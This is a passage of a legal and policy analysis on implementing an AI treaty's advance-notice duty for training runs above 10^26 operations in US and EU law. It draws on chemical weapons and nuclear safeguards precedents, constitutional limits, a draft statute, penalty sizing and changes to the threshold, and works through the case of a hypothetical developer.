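The clause addressed to states is 22 words long. To put a comparable duty on chemical companies, the United States needed the 28-page *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* and Commerce Department regulations. The extra pages mostly cover details a company would need to know, such as which office receives the report, who may read it and what happens if the company doesn't send it.

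### What the chemical weapons act adds to the treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and makes governments account for industrial chemicals that someone could turn into them. Article VII requires each party to take the measures needed under its legal system to carry out the convention, including passing criminal laws that apply to people and companies on its territory. Each party must also name a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and must tell the OPCW what measures it has taken. An AI treaty should also require governments to report their measures to the treaty body, because this would make it hard for a government to hide that it hasn't passed the necessary law.

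Congress made the State Department the national authority, but companies file reports with the Commerce Department. The act applies to any "person", which it defines to include partnerships, institutions, state governments and foreign governments. A similar definition in an AI statute would cover universities and state-owned laboratories, which the word "company" might not include.

Section 401 requires anyone in the United States who makes, processes, uses, imports or exports a covered chemical, or "proposes to" do so, to keep records and submit the reports that regulations require. An AI statute would also need to cover proposed activity, because Larkfield's notice is due while its training run is still planned. Section 401 also limits the reports to the minimum the OPCW needs and directs agencies to avoid collecting information already provided under another law.

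The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sets the quantities that trigger a declaration. They are in its regulations, which follow the convention's annexes, and not in the act. Under the bureau's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals*, a site must file a declaration if any of its plants handles more than 1 kilogram of BZ, an incapacitating agent, 100 kilograms of either of two other substances, or 1 tonne of any other Schedule 2 chemical. The threshold rises to 30 tonnes in Counsel Stack's *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals* and to 200 tonnes in the bureau's *Activities Involving Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals*, which covers most other organic chemicals.

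Schedule 2 sites become subject to OPCW inspection only above ten times the declaration threshold. If an AI statute copied this ratio and set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, Larkfield's run of 3 × 10^26 would have to be reported but would not be subject to inspection. To allow inspection of runs that size, a drafter would have to lower the reporting threshold or abandon the ratio.

The regulations also use examples to explain how to count quantities. A plant that made 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol, a raw material for mustard gas, and used up 300 kilograms has nothing to declare, because the one-tonne limit applies to each activity separately. A plant that made 800 kilograms in pure form and another 300 in a 32% mixture must declare 1,100 kilograms. Larkfield's model trained in four stages raises the same kind of problem, and a regulation can settle it with a paragraph of arithmetic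 that would be out of place in a treaty.

Before an inspection, the government must ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant. For a routine visit, a judge must see evidence that the site has to report and that the OPCW chose it by the convention's procedures. If another country has accused the United States of a violation and demanded an inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. An FBI agent accompanies every team, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join, presumably so that a treaty visit does not become a search for unrelated offences.

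The confidentiality rules would interest AI developers most. The act exempts companies' confidential business information from public records requests, and an official who leaks it can go to prison for up to five years. But the act expressly requires disclosure to the OPCW in accordance with the convention. If a president relied on the Defense Production Act instead, the government might be unable to forward a report that Larkfield had marked confidential. A company that loses trade secrets through an inspection can sue the United States for compensation. Once the company produces initial evidence of the loss, the government has to disprove the claim.

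Under the original act, a company that wilfully failed to report faced a fine of up to $5,000 per violation, and one that obstructed an inspection faced up to $25,000 a day. eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* now puts these maximums at $9,624 and $48,119. Knowing violations can also bring a year in prison. Before paying a civil fine, a company can get a hearing before an administrative law judge and then go to a federal appeals court. The act also lets district courts order a company to comply, so the government need not rely on the Chicago sewage case to get an injunction.

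Congress also added limits that conflict with the convention. The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the convention gives governments no right to refuse an inspection that another party has demanded. No sample may leave the country for analysis, although the convention provides for analysis in approved laboratories abroad. Using these sections could therefore put the United States in breach even if every official involved obeyed American law. Another provision keeps "research data" out of inspections unless the convention requires access. If legislators copied that provision into an AI statute but left out the exception for required access, inspectors could see very little, because almost everything worth checking about a training run is research data.

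### Three years to the first declaration

The United States had no implementing statute when it ratified the convention, a few days before the convention entered into force. The Senate passed a *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*, but the act that became law was enacted more than a year later. The dates below come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention* (2000).

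| Step | Date | Full months since ratification |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | 25 April 1997 | 0 |
| Implementing act | 21 October 1998 | 17 |
| Executive order dividing the work among agencies | June 1999 | 26 |
| Commerce Department regulations take effect | 30 December 1999 | 32 |
| Companies' first filings due | 30 March 2000 | 35 |
| Government announces its first industry declarations | 8 May 2000 | 36 |

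The first declarations covered 84 sites, and the department was still processing about 475 more. By then the OPCW had carried out over 300 industrial inspections elsewhere, some at foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999. When that proved impossible, it moved some of the inspections to other countries, whose governments resented the extra burden, according to the Arms Control Association.

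Half of the delay came after Congress acted. Section 401 left the reporting duty to regulations, which officials were to issue "expeditiously" but by no set date, and companies had nothing to file until they did. The Arms Control Association blames years of "bureaucratic wrangling" between agencies. Money was also short, and the Commerce Department planned to host far fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted. In 36 months, Larkfield could complete fifteen 70-day runs.

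### The Additional Protocol's opposite order

The United States ratified the Additional Protocol, a nuclear safeguards agreement, only after completing every other step. The protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information about civil nuclear work and more access to the sites where it takes place. The United States already had a safeguards agreement with the agency, and signed the protocol on 12 June 1998 mainly to encourage other countries to accept it.

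President Bush did not send the Additional Protocol to the Senate until May 2002 (Lugar 2004, *Additional Protocol to the Agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency*). The Senate consented in March 2004, and the president signed an implementing act in December 2006. An executive order followed in February 2008 and final regulations in October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008) required companies to file their first reports by 1 December 2008. The protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009 (IAEA, *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*), so officials should have had the companies' information five weeks before the United States had any obligation to report to the agency under the protocol.

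The whole process took more than ten and a half years, but the implementing act was only one cause of the delay. Almost four years passed before the Senate received the text. Crail, in *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol*, also points to the Senate's demand that the president certify safeguards to keep inspectors from seeing information of direct importance to national security. Several agencies had to write new procedures to meet that demand.

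The protocol is also a closer precedent for AI in one respect, because it covers research. American companies must report certain work on uranium enrichment and nuclear fuel reprocessing even if it involves neither nuclear material nor government money. They only have to give a general description of the work and its location, and a notice about a training run could be about as short.

### Where Congress gets the power

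Congress can pass laws only on subjects the Constitution assigns to it, but a treaty can add to those subjects. In 1913 Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, and two federal courts held that the birds were a matter for the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the same birds, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued Ray Holland, a federal game warden, to stop him from enforcing the new law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled for Holland by seven votes to two. Justice Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, so was a statute that was a necessary and proper means of carrying it out.

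A prosecution under the criminal part of the chemical weapons act later tested how far this power goes. After learning that her husband had made her friend pregnant, Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices voted to overturn the conviction, six of them by reading the act narrowly. The six found no clear sign that Congress had meant to reach a purely local crime that state law already covered, and they did not reconsider *Missouri v. Holland*. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have held that a treaty does not enlarge the subjects on which Congress may legislate.

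A reporting statute for AI could survive even if their view prevailed, because Congress also has power over interstate and foreign commerce. Larkfield buys chips from other states and countries, spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run and sells the result nationally. A model built only for internal use is a slightly harder case. But in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit cannabis that patients grew at home for their own use, because growing it could affect the national market, and training a large model is much more obviously an economic activity. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an AI bill, already uses this basis. Its July version described its purpose as oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce".

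The commerce power has the practical advantage that Congress can use it before any treaty exists and after the United States withdraws from one. A drafter should cite both powers and say plainly that the duty applies to runs within a single state, which would leave little room for the argument that succeeded in *Bond*.

### One vote in Congress or two

If a treaty needs a statute, the president must win the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and then get both houses to pass a bill. With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress approves the agreement and changes domestic law in a single act. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) counts 16 comprehensive free trade agreements that the United States made this way between 1985 and 2020. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued in court that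 it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political question.

If every senator votes, a treaty needs 67 votes, and the bill to implement it normally needs 60 to get past a filibuster. The single act avoids the 67-vote requirement and addresses the complaint that a treaty lets the president and the Senate regulate Americans without the House of Representatives.

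The practice is firmest for trade, where the Constitution gives Congress express powers. It has been used at least once in arms control, when Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons by joint resolution, but senators might still insist that an AI security agreement come to them as a treaty. Until it expired in 2021, a special procedure also guaranteed trade agreements a vote without amendments. Without a similar procedure, members could rewrite parts of an AI agreement that other governments had already signed, and the negotiators would have to start again.

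Larkfield's position would be much the same under both procedures if Congress wrote the duty into the statute itself. The company would have to obey a federal law whether or not the treaty was self-executing.

### A short statute for the model clause

The following skeleton would carry out the state-addressed clause in the United States:

> **1. Definitions.** "Training run" means all computation used to produce or update one AI model, including stages carried out separately or by an affiliate or contractor. "Developer" means any person who directs a training run, whether or not that person owns the chips.
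>
> **2. Notice.** A developer shall notify the Secretary of Commerce at least 35 days before starting, in the United States, a training run that it expects to exceed 10^26 operations. A developer that first expects this after the run has started shall notify the Secretary within two days and shall not exceed 10^26 operations until 35 days after the notice.
>
> **3. Transmission.** The Secretary shall send each notice to the Secretariat, on the developer's behalf, within five days of receiving it.
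>
> **4. Records and inspection.** A developer shall keep records of the run's planned size, actual size and location for five years. The Secretary may inspect these records and the computing facility with the developer's consent or a warrant.
>
> **5. Confidentiality.** The Secretary may disclose a notice only to the Secretariat, to committees of Congress and for enforcement. An official who knowingly discloses it to anyone else commits an offence.
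>
> **6. Enforcement.** A developer that violates section 2 is liable to a civil penalty of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or twice the market price of the computing power it used before section 2 allowed it to, whichever is higher. A district court may order a developer to give notice and to suspend a run until the notice period has ended.
>
> **7. Appeal.** A developer may request a hearing before an administrative law judge and, within 30 days of the final decision, petition a court of appeals.
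>
> **8. Commencement.** Section 3 applies while the treaty is in force for the United States. The other sections apply from 90 days after enactment, whether or not the Secretary has issued regulations.

Section 2 requires 35 days' notice, five more than the treaty, to give officials time to forward it. With only 30 days, Larkfield could tell the Commerce Department on 1 September about a run starting on 1 October. If officials then took five days to forward the notice, the Secretariat would receive it late and the United States would be in breach. The extra days move the company's deadline to 27 August. The model clause has the developer notify the Secretariat, so section 3 has the government forward the notice on the developer's behalf. A cautious drafter would also have the treaty expressly allow notice through a national authority.

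Section 2 covers training runs in the United States, whoever carries them out. If Larkfield trained a model in France, French or EU law would have to cover the run. Congress could extend the duty to American developers' runs abroad, and should consider doing so if many countries stay outside the treaty. However, this extension would require some companies to file the same information twice.

The last words of section 8 are meant to prevent a repeat of the months lost in 1998 and 1999. Officials could still issue forms and worked examples, but a developer could send notice by ordinary letter in the meantime. The statute also needs an appropriation, because without staff the Commerce Department could not forward notices in five days or inspect anything.

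### How large the fine should be

At $2 an hour for each of its 100,000 chips, Larkfield spends $200,000 an hour on computing. The chemical act's current maximum penalty for a missing report, $9,624, would pay for less than three minutes of that. The daily maximum for obstructing an inspection would pay for about a quarter of an hour. Inflation also erodes fixed sums. Congress set the maximum for a missing report at $5,000 in 1998, and only later inflation adjustments have preserved its real value.

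A fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company. If Larkfield has a turnover of $2 billion, a maximum of 3%, the rate the EU uses for AI models, comes to $60 million. That may still be too small. Suppose Larkfield finishes its plan at the end of September and has no other work for its chips. Waiting 35 days would cost it $168 million in idle computing, so starting at once and paying the maximum fine would leave it $108 million better off.

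The second measure in section 6 is meant for this case. If Larkfield gave notice on the day it started, it would use 35 days of computing too early, worth $168 million, and could be fined twice that, $336 million. The amount is doubled because the violation may go unnoticed. A developer that expected to be caught more than half the time, and to pay the maximum when caught, would do better to wait. The measure would also deter a new company that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing, for which a fine of 3% of turnover would be trivial.

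These fines are maximums. Under the chemical act, the judge must consider the violator's culpability, its ability to pay and whether it had a compliance programme. An AI statute could apply the same factors to a developer that miscounted in good faith. The power to suspend a run may deter more than either fine, because Larkfield would lose both money and time against its competitors during a 35-day interruption.

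### Bills and state laws that could carry the duty

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 could include such a section. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. No AI treaty body exists yet, so all three would need new wording requiring notices to be forwarded. They differ in how much else a drafter would have to add.

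The SAFE AI Act comes closest. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally, and the regulator could require limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs include computing power, so the regulator could probably make developers disclose their plans. The bill still lacks a fixed deadline before training, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. It is also just a discussion draft, though it is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

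Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is a heavier burden than a notice, but it would come too late, because Larkfield could finish its training run before needing approval. A drafter would have to add a first stage to the licence, requiring the developer to file before training.

The FRONTIER Act is mainly about transparency, so a notice would fit easily beside its other disclosures. The version introduced in July 2026 combined audits, risk assessments and incident reports, with requirements that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte described it as covering developers that spend substantially on AI research and development. Spending is a poor trigger for a treaty duty that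 depends on the size of a single training run, because a developer could spend heavily in a given year without training anything above 10^26 operations, while another could exceed that threshold and spend less. The bill would need a second trigger based on computing power. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, but a duty to give notice would not require them.

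None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Unless they are enacted first, the bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A drafter could add the missing section before the new versions are filed.

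California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, already uses the right threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the reports it requires to the state cover "critical safety incidents", which happen after a model exists, so Larkfield would have no duty to announce a training run in advance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that developers need not report near misses either. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals what Larkfield would spend on five hours of training.

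A state could not carry out the treaty alone, even though California could add an advance notice requirement and the three federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress to consent to their agreements with foreign powers. A state law that conflicted with a federal agreement could fail, as California's insurance law did, and developers could train elsewhere. Illinois has also passed a frontier model bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but a duty that the whole United States owes to other countries should not depend on which state has the data centre.

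### Passing the statute before ratification

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, so Congress had a settled text for more than four years before the United States ratified it. If Congress had worked on the implementing law during those years, most of the three-year delay could have passed before any US declaration was due. For an AI treaty, the Senate can require Congress to pass the statute before ratification by consenting on condition that the president first certify that the statute is in force and the Commerce Department is ready to receive notices.

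The main objection to an early statute is that it burdens American developers but not their foreign rivals, and gives up something negotiators might have traded. Section 8 of the skeleton reduces both problems by having developers at first notify only their own government, and by keeping the information in the country until the treaty binds the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes much the same sequence, in which companies first notify their own governments before large training runs and an international agency later monitors the national systems.

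Negotiators may also change the text after Congress has legislated. If they lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, the statute would cover too few runs and Congress would have to amend it before ratification. Amending it would be easier than writing a new law, because the agency, the forms and the penalties would already exist. The more serious risk is that a government that insists on having everything ready first may take ten years to join, as the Additional Protocol illustrates. Senators could keep work inside the executive branch from holding up ratification indefinitely by putting deadlines in their conditions, such as 180 days for the Commerce Department's preparations.

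## Constitutional limits on compelled reports and on changes to the threshold

Neither a treaty nor a statute can override constitutional rights, so courts could refuse to enforce part of a reporting duty even if it won 67 votes in the Senate and a majority in both houses of Congress. The leading case is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Courts-martial had convicted two women, without a jury, of murdering their husbands, who were American servicemen, in England and Japan. The United States had agreements with both countries that let its military try such cases, but the Supreme Court held that the military could not try the women. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation could confer power "free from the restraints of the Constitution".

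Only three other justices joined Black's opinion, but the Court has since treated the rule as well established. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), it struck down a ban on signs near embassies in Washington if the signs brought foreign governments into disrepute. The ban's defenders had argued that it helped the United States meet its duty to protect embassies' dignity.

The rule applies to the two model clauses and to any statute that implements them. Larkfield, as a company, has rights to free speech and against unreasonable searches. But it cannot withhold a report on the ground that the contents might incriminate it, because the Supreme Court has long limited the privilege against self-incrimination to natural persons.

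### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most lenient about requirements to include short factual statements with a product or service. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer whose advertisement said clients would owe no legal fees if they lost but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. Under that decision, a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

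The Court showed how narrow this exception can be in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to tell patients about the state's free or low-cost services, which included abortion. It also required unlicensed centres to state, in up to 13 languages, that they had no licence. The Court held, by five votes to four, that both rules probably violated the First Amendment. The first rule concerned the state's services, not the clinics', and dealt with a controversial subject. The second was too burdensome, and California had not shown that the problem it was meant to address existed.

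A California law required large social media companies to report regularly to the state's attorney general on how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and the attorney general published the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this part of the law made the companies give opinions on contested subjects. The court applied strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and found that the requirement would probably fail.

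Larkfield's notice would go only to officials and the Secretariat, which should make it easier to defend against a free speech challenge. In 2011 another federal appeals court rejected an investment firm's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, noting that the firm was reporting only to the commission. If confidential factual reports raised serious free speech problems, much of tax and financial regulation would be in doubt.

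A duty to report confidentially can still violate the First Amendment, and what a company must report matters at least as much as who will read it. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their major donors to the attorney general in confidence. That case concerned freedom of association, and the state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the forms online. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that online businesses assess, in confidential reports, how their services might harm children. The court was not persuaded by the state's argument that the reports fell outside the First Amendment because they were not public.

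### Recent rulings on disclosure laws

The Ninth Circuit again distinguished between facts and opinions on 9 November 2026, in a challenge to two California climate laws. One requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, and later from their suppliers and customers. The other requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks.

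A divided panel left the first duty in force. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated these reports as commercial speech because they contain factual information about a company's operations and are relevant to investors' decisions. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial public interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest. It did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied.

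The duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions and the whole of the second law probably fail strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that other companies hold the emissions data, so a reporting company would often have to estimate it. The second law's risk reports require predictions about future legislation, lawsuits and reputational harm. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is preliminary, and a lower court must still decide whether the rest of the first law can survive without the supplier and customer provision. An AI statute should state that its sections are severable, so that the basic notice requirement survives if a court strikes down another demand.

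xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is challenging a law closer to the subject. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data on 12 topics. xAI argues that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets. In March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, treating the summaries as probably commercial speech and applying intermediate scrutiny. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), Bernal found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win but not a likelihood. The Ninth Circuit heard the company's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had not published a decision ten days later and that the law remained in force.

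xAI wants courts to limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or accompany an offer to sell something. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that this would call many proposed AI transparency rules into question. A confidential notice of a training run would probably not qualify for *Zauderer* even now, because it does not appear in an advertisement or inform a customer. It doesn't fit the reasoning in the climate case perfectly either, since investors would never see it. The government's better argument is that this is an ordinary regulatory filing. If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, the government could cite national security, though it would have to show why it needed each item in the notice.

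The skeleton statute should therefore specify the contents:

> A notice shall state the developer's name and the run's planned start date, number of operations and location. It need not assess the model's risks.

A planned size differs from the risk reports in the climate case, though Larkfield could object that both are predictions. The company has already booked the chips and set the schedule, and it is reporting its own plan. Requiring it to estimate the chance that the model would help someone build a weapon would be much harder to defend. Congress could get that information in other ways, such as by having government scientists test the model.

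### Searches and business records

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, affects what officials can do after they receive the notice. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they were punished for refusing it. The hotels did not challenge the duty to keep the records.

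The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. When it refused to add hotels, it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. A government would therefore be unwise to assume that AI development qualifies.

A written demand for records is easier to justify than a visit. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and set a lenient test: the agency must have authority to ask, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. In 1974 the Court also upheld a rule requiring banks to report large cash transactions to the government. Larkfield's four-item notice should easily pass the *Morton Salt* test.

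Section 4 of the skeleton requires consent or a warrant for inspections, which follows the chemical weapons act and should satisfy *Patel*. Congress could also let the Commerce Department subpoena records, provided Larkfield could challenge the subpoena in court before paying any penalty. A duty to hand over all training code and give inspectors continuous access to data would be much more intrusive and would need its own safeguards.

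When one party to the Chemical Weapons Convention demands an inspection of another, the inspected country must grant the greatest degree of access consistent with its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches. An AI treaty needs a similar provision, because without one a judge who refused a warrant could put the United States in breach.

Trade secrets are also property under the Constitution. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company had given pesticide data to the government under a statute that promised confidentiality. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the data could amount to a taking, for which the government would owe compensation. If the Secretariat leaked Larkfield's plans, Larkfield might make a similar claim against the United States, but it would still have to send the notice.

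### Limits in EU law

In 2017 the CJEU found that a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter ranks above such agreements, so the EU could not conclude this one without changes.

Article 16 of the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business, but governments can restrict it more easily than most other rights. A restriction must have a legal basis, serve a public interest and be proportionate. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the CJEU upheld a rule requiring a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to let rivals use short extracts for news and to charge them no more than the cost of providing access. A duty to file a short notice would almost certainly meet these conditions, while an open-ended power to delay a training run would be more vulnerable to challenge.

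Unlike American law, EU law gives companies some protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem* (1989), the CJEU held that the European Commission could make a company answer factual questions and hand over documents in a competition case, but could not force it to admit an infringement. The Commission could therefore ask Larkfield when a run began and how many chips it used, but not why Larkfield hid the run. An ordinary notice does not raise this problem, because the company sends it before doing anything wrong.

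### Why the threshold will have to change

A reporting duty that satisfies all these limits could still miss the most important models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of AI capabilities. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter points out in reply that "most" does not rule out larger models. Even so, Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models without sending a notice under either model clause.

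IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, although it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers.

Growth in the number of models also creates pressure to raise thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, roughly twice as many as will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concludes that regulators must either cope with a growing number of models or raise their thresholds over time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends updating thresholds regularly and using other measures alongside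 computing power.

Pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, could serve as an additional measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses it as a basis for limits on AI development but notes that it does not reflect the later reinforcement learning stage. It would also be awkward as a trigger for advance notice, because before training begins developers can calculate the planned number of operations but can only forecast the loss.

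### Methyl bromide and the D.C. Circuit

Amending a treaty can take years, so drafters usually want to let the treaty body change the threshold. The main American precedent on such changes concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming the pesticide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties would approve later. In March 2004 they approved 8,942 tonnes of critical uses for the United States in 2005. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks.

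The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that allowed these maximum amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued, arguing that the treaty parties' decisions also required the EPA to reduce new production if stocks were available, reserve the stocks for critical users, and check whether users could manage with less.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the EPA. It held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them. The Protocol set no conditions for the exemption and recorded only that the parties would agree on critical uses later, which the judges called an "agreement to agree". The decisions filled this gap in the treaty instead of interpreting its words, and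 nothing in the Protocol suggested that they would bind national courts.

The court also had constitutional concerns. If the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges imagined a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany whose parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. Nobody, they wrote, would think the later agreement had changed American law. They avoided the constitutional problem by reading the Protocol as creating a continuing political commitment.

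Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. The objection has some force, because without the 2004 decision the treaty would have banned the 7,659 tonnes. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, relied on the narrower ground that the treaty left the details to later agreement. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), a journal note on the case, describes the constitutional remarks as dicta, which do not bind later courts.

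An AI treaty with a threshold of 10^26 and a procedure for changing it would leave less to later decisions than the Montreal Protocol did, but a company could still cite the court's constitutional remarks to challenge any change that neither Congress nor an American agency had adopted. If Larkfield's duty came from a self-executing treaty alone, the original threshold might bind the company but a later, lower one might not.

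### Decisions of treaty bodies in EU law

The CJEU is more willing to apply such decisions. Salih Zeki Sevince, a Turkish worker in the Netherlands, relied on decisions of the EEC–Turkey council when he applied to extend his residence permit. In *Sevince* (1990), the CJEU held that these decisions could have direct effect under the same test as the EEC–Turkey agreement. Sevince lost on the facts, because for much of the time he had worked only while appealing against the refusal of his permit.

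Sevince was claiming a right against a government under decisions that had not been officially published. The CJEU held that he could still rely on them, but that the lack of publication might prevent authorities from applying them against a private person. A treaty body that lowered its threshold would therefore have to publish the change before anyone could use it against Larkfield. The EU could avoid the remaining doubt by changing the AI Act's own threshold.

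### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

Suppose that, some years after the treaty takes effect, the treaty body votes on 1 March to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, effective 1 April. Larkfield plans to start a second run of 5 × 10^25 operations on 1 July, which would take about 12 days on its 100,000 chips. The run exceeds only the new threshold. The skeleton statute requires 35 days' notice, so if the new threshold applies to Larkfield, its notice is due by 27 May.

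| Type of US statute | When the new threshold becomes US law | Must Larkfield report the July run? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | When Congress amends the statute | Only if Congress acts in time |
| Adopts treaty changes automatically | 1 April | Yes, by 27 May |
| Lets the Commerce Department adopt changes | 15 June, if it works quickly | No |

Congress used all three methods for the Montreal Protocol. It defined the Protocol to include later "adjustments" by the parties, so the statute adopts those automatically. For methyl bromide, it told the EPA not to make the phase-out stricter than the Protocol's schedule as of 21 October 1998. It also left the rules on critical uses to the EPA.

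A fixed statute is the safest option in court, but it would put the United States in breach of the clause addressed to states from 1 April, and Congress might take years to amend the statute.

A statute that automatically adopts changes to the threshold keeps the country in compliance, but Larkfield could argue that Congress had handed its power to foreign governments. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on the clause that adopts adjustments, so whether it is valid remains an open question. Automatic adoption also creates a timing problem. Notice of a run starting on 10 April would have been due 35 days earlier, on 6 March, when the old threshold still applied. Under the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, an emergency change that lapsed after 30 days would end before the 35-day notice period did.

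**The agency method** is slower but easier to defend. If the Commerce Department proposed a rule on 15 March, took comments for a month and published the final version on 15 May, the rule could normally take effect in mid-June. With 35 days' notice, it would first apply to runs starting on 20 July. This timetable is optimistic, since the department took 14 months to put its chemical weapons regulations into effect. The foreign affairs exception to the usual procedure might save time, but a developer could challenge its use.

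The Supreme Court gave this method some support in 2025, when it upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company works out the fund's financial needs, but the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. The treaty body could likewise propose a number that an American official was free to reject. A new section of the skeleton could provide:

> **9. Changes to the threshold.** If the treaty body changes its threshold, the Secretary may by rule adopt the same figure after finding that the change would help protect national security. The Secretary may not adopt a figure below 10^24 operations. The rule applies only to runs that start at least 35 days after it takes effect.

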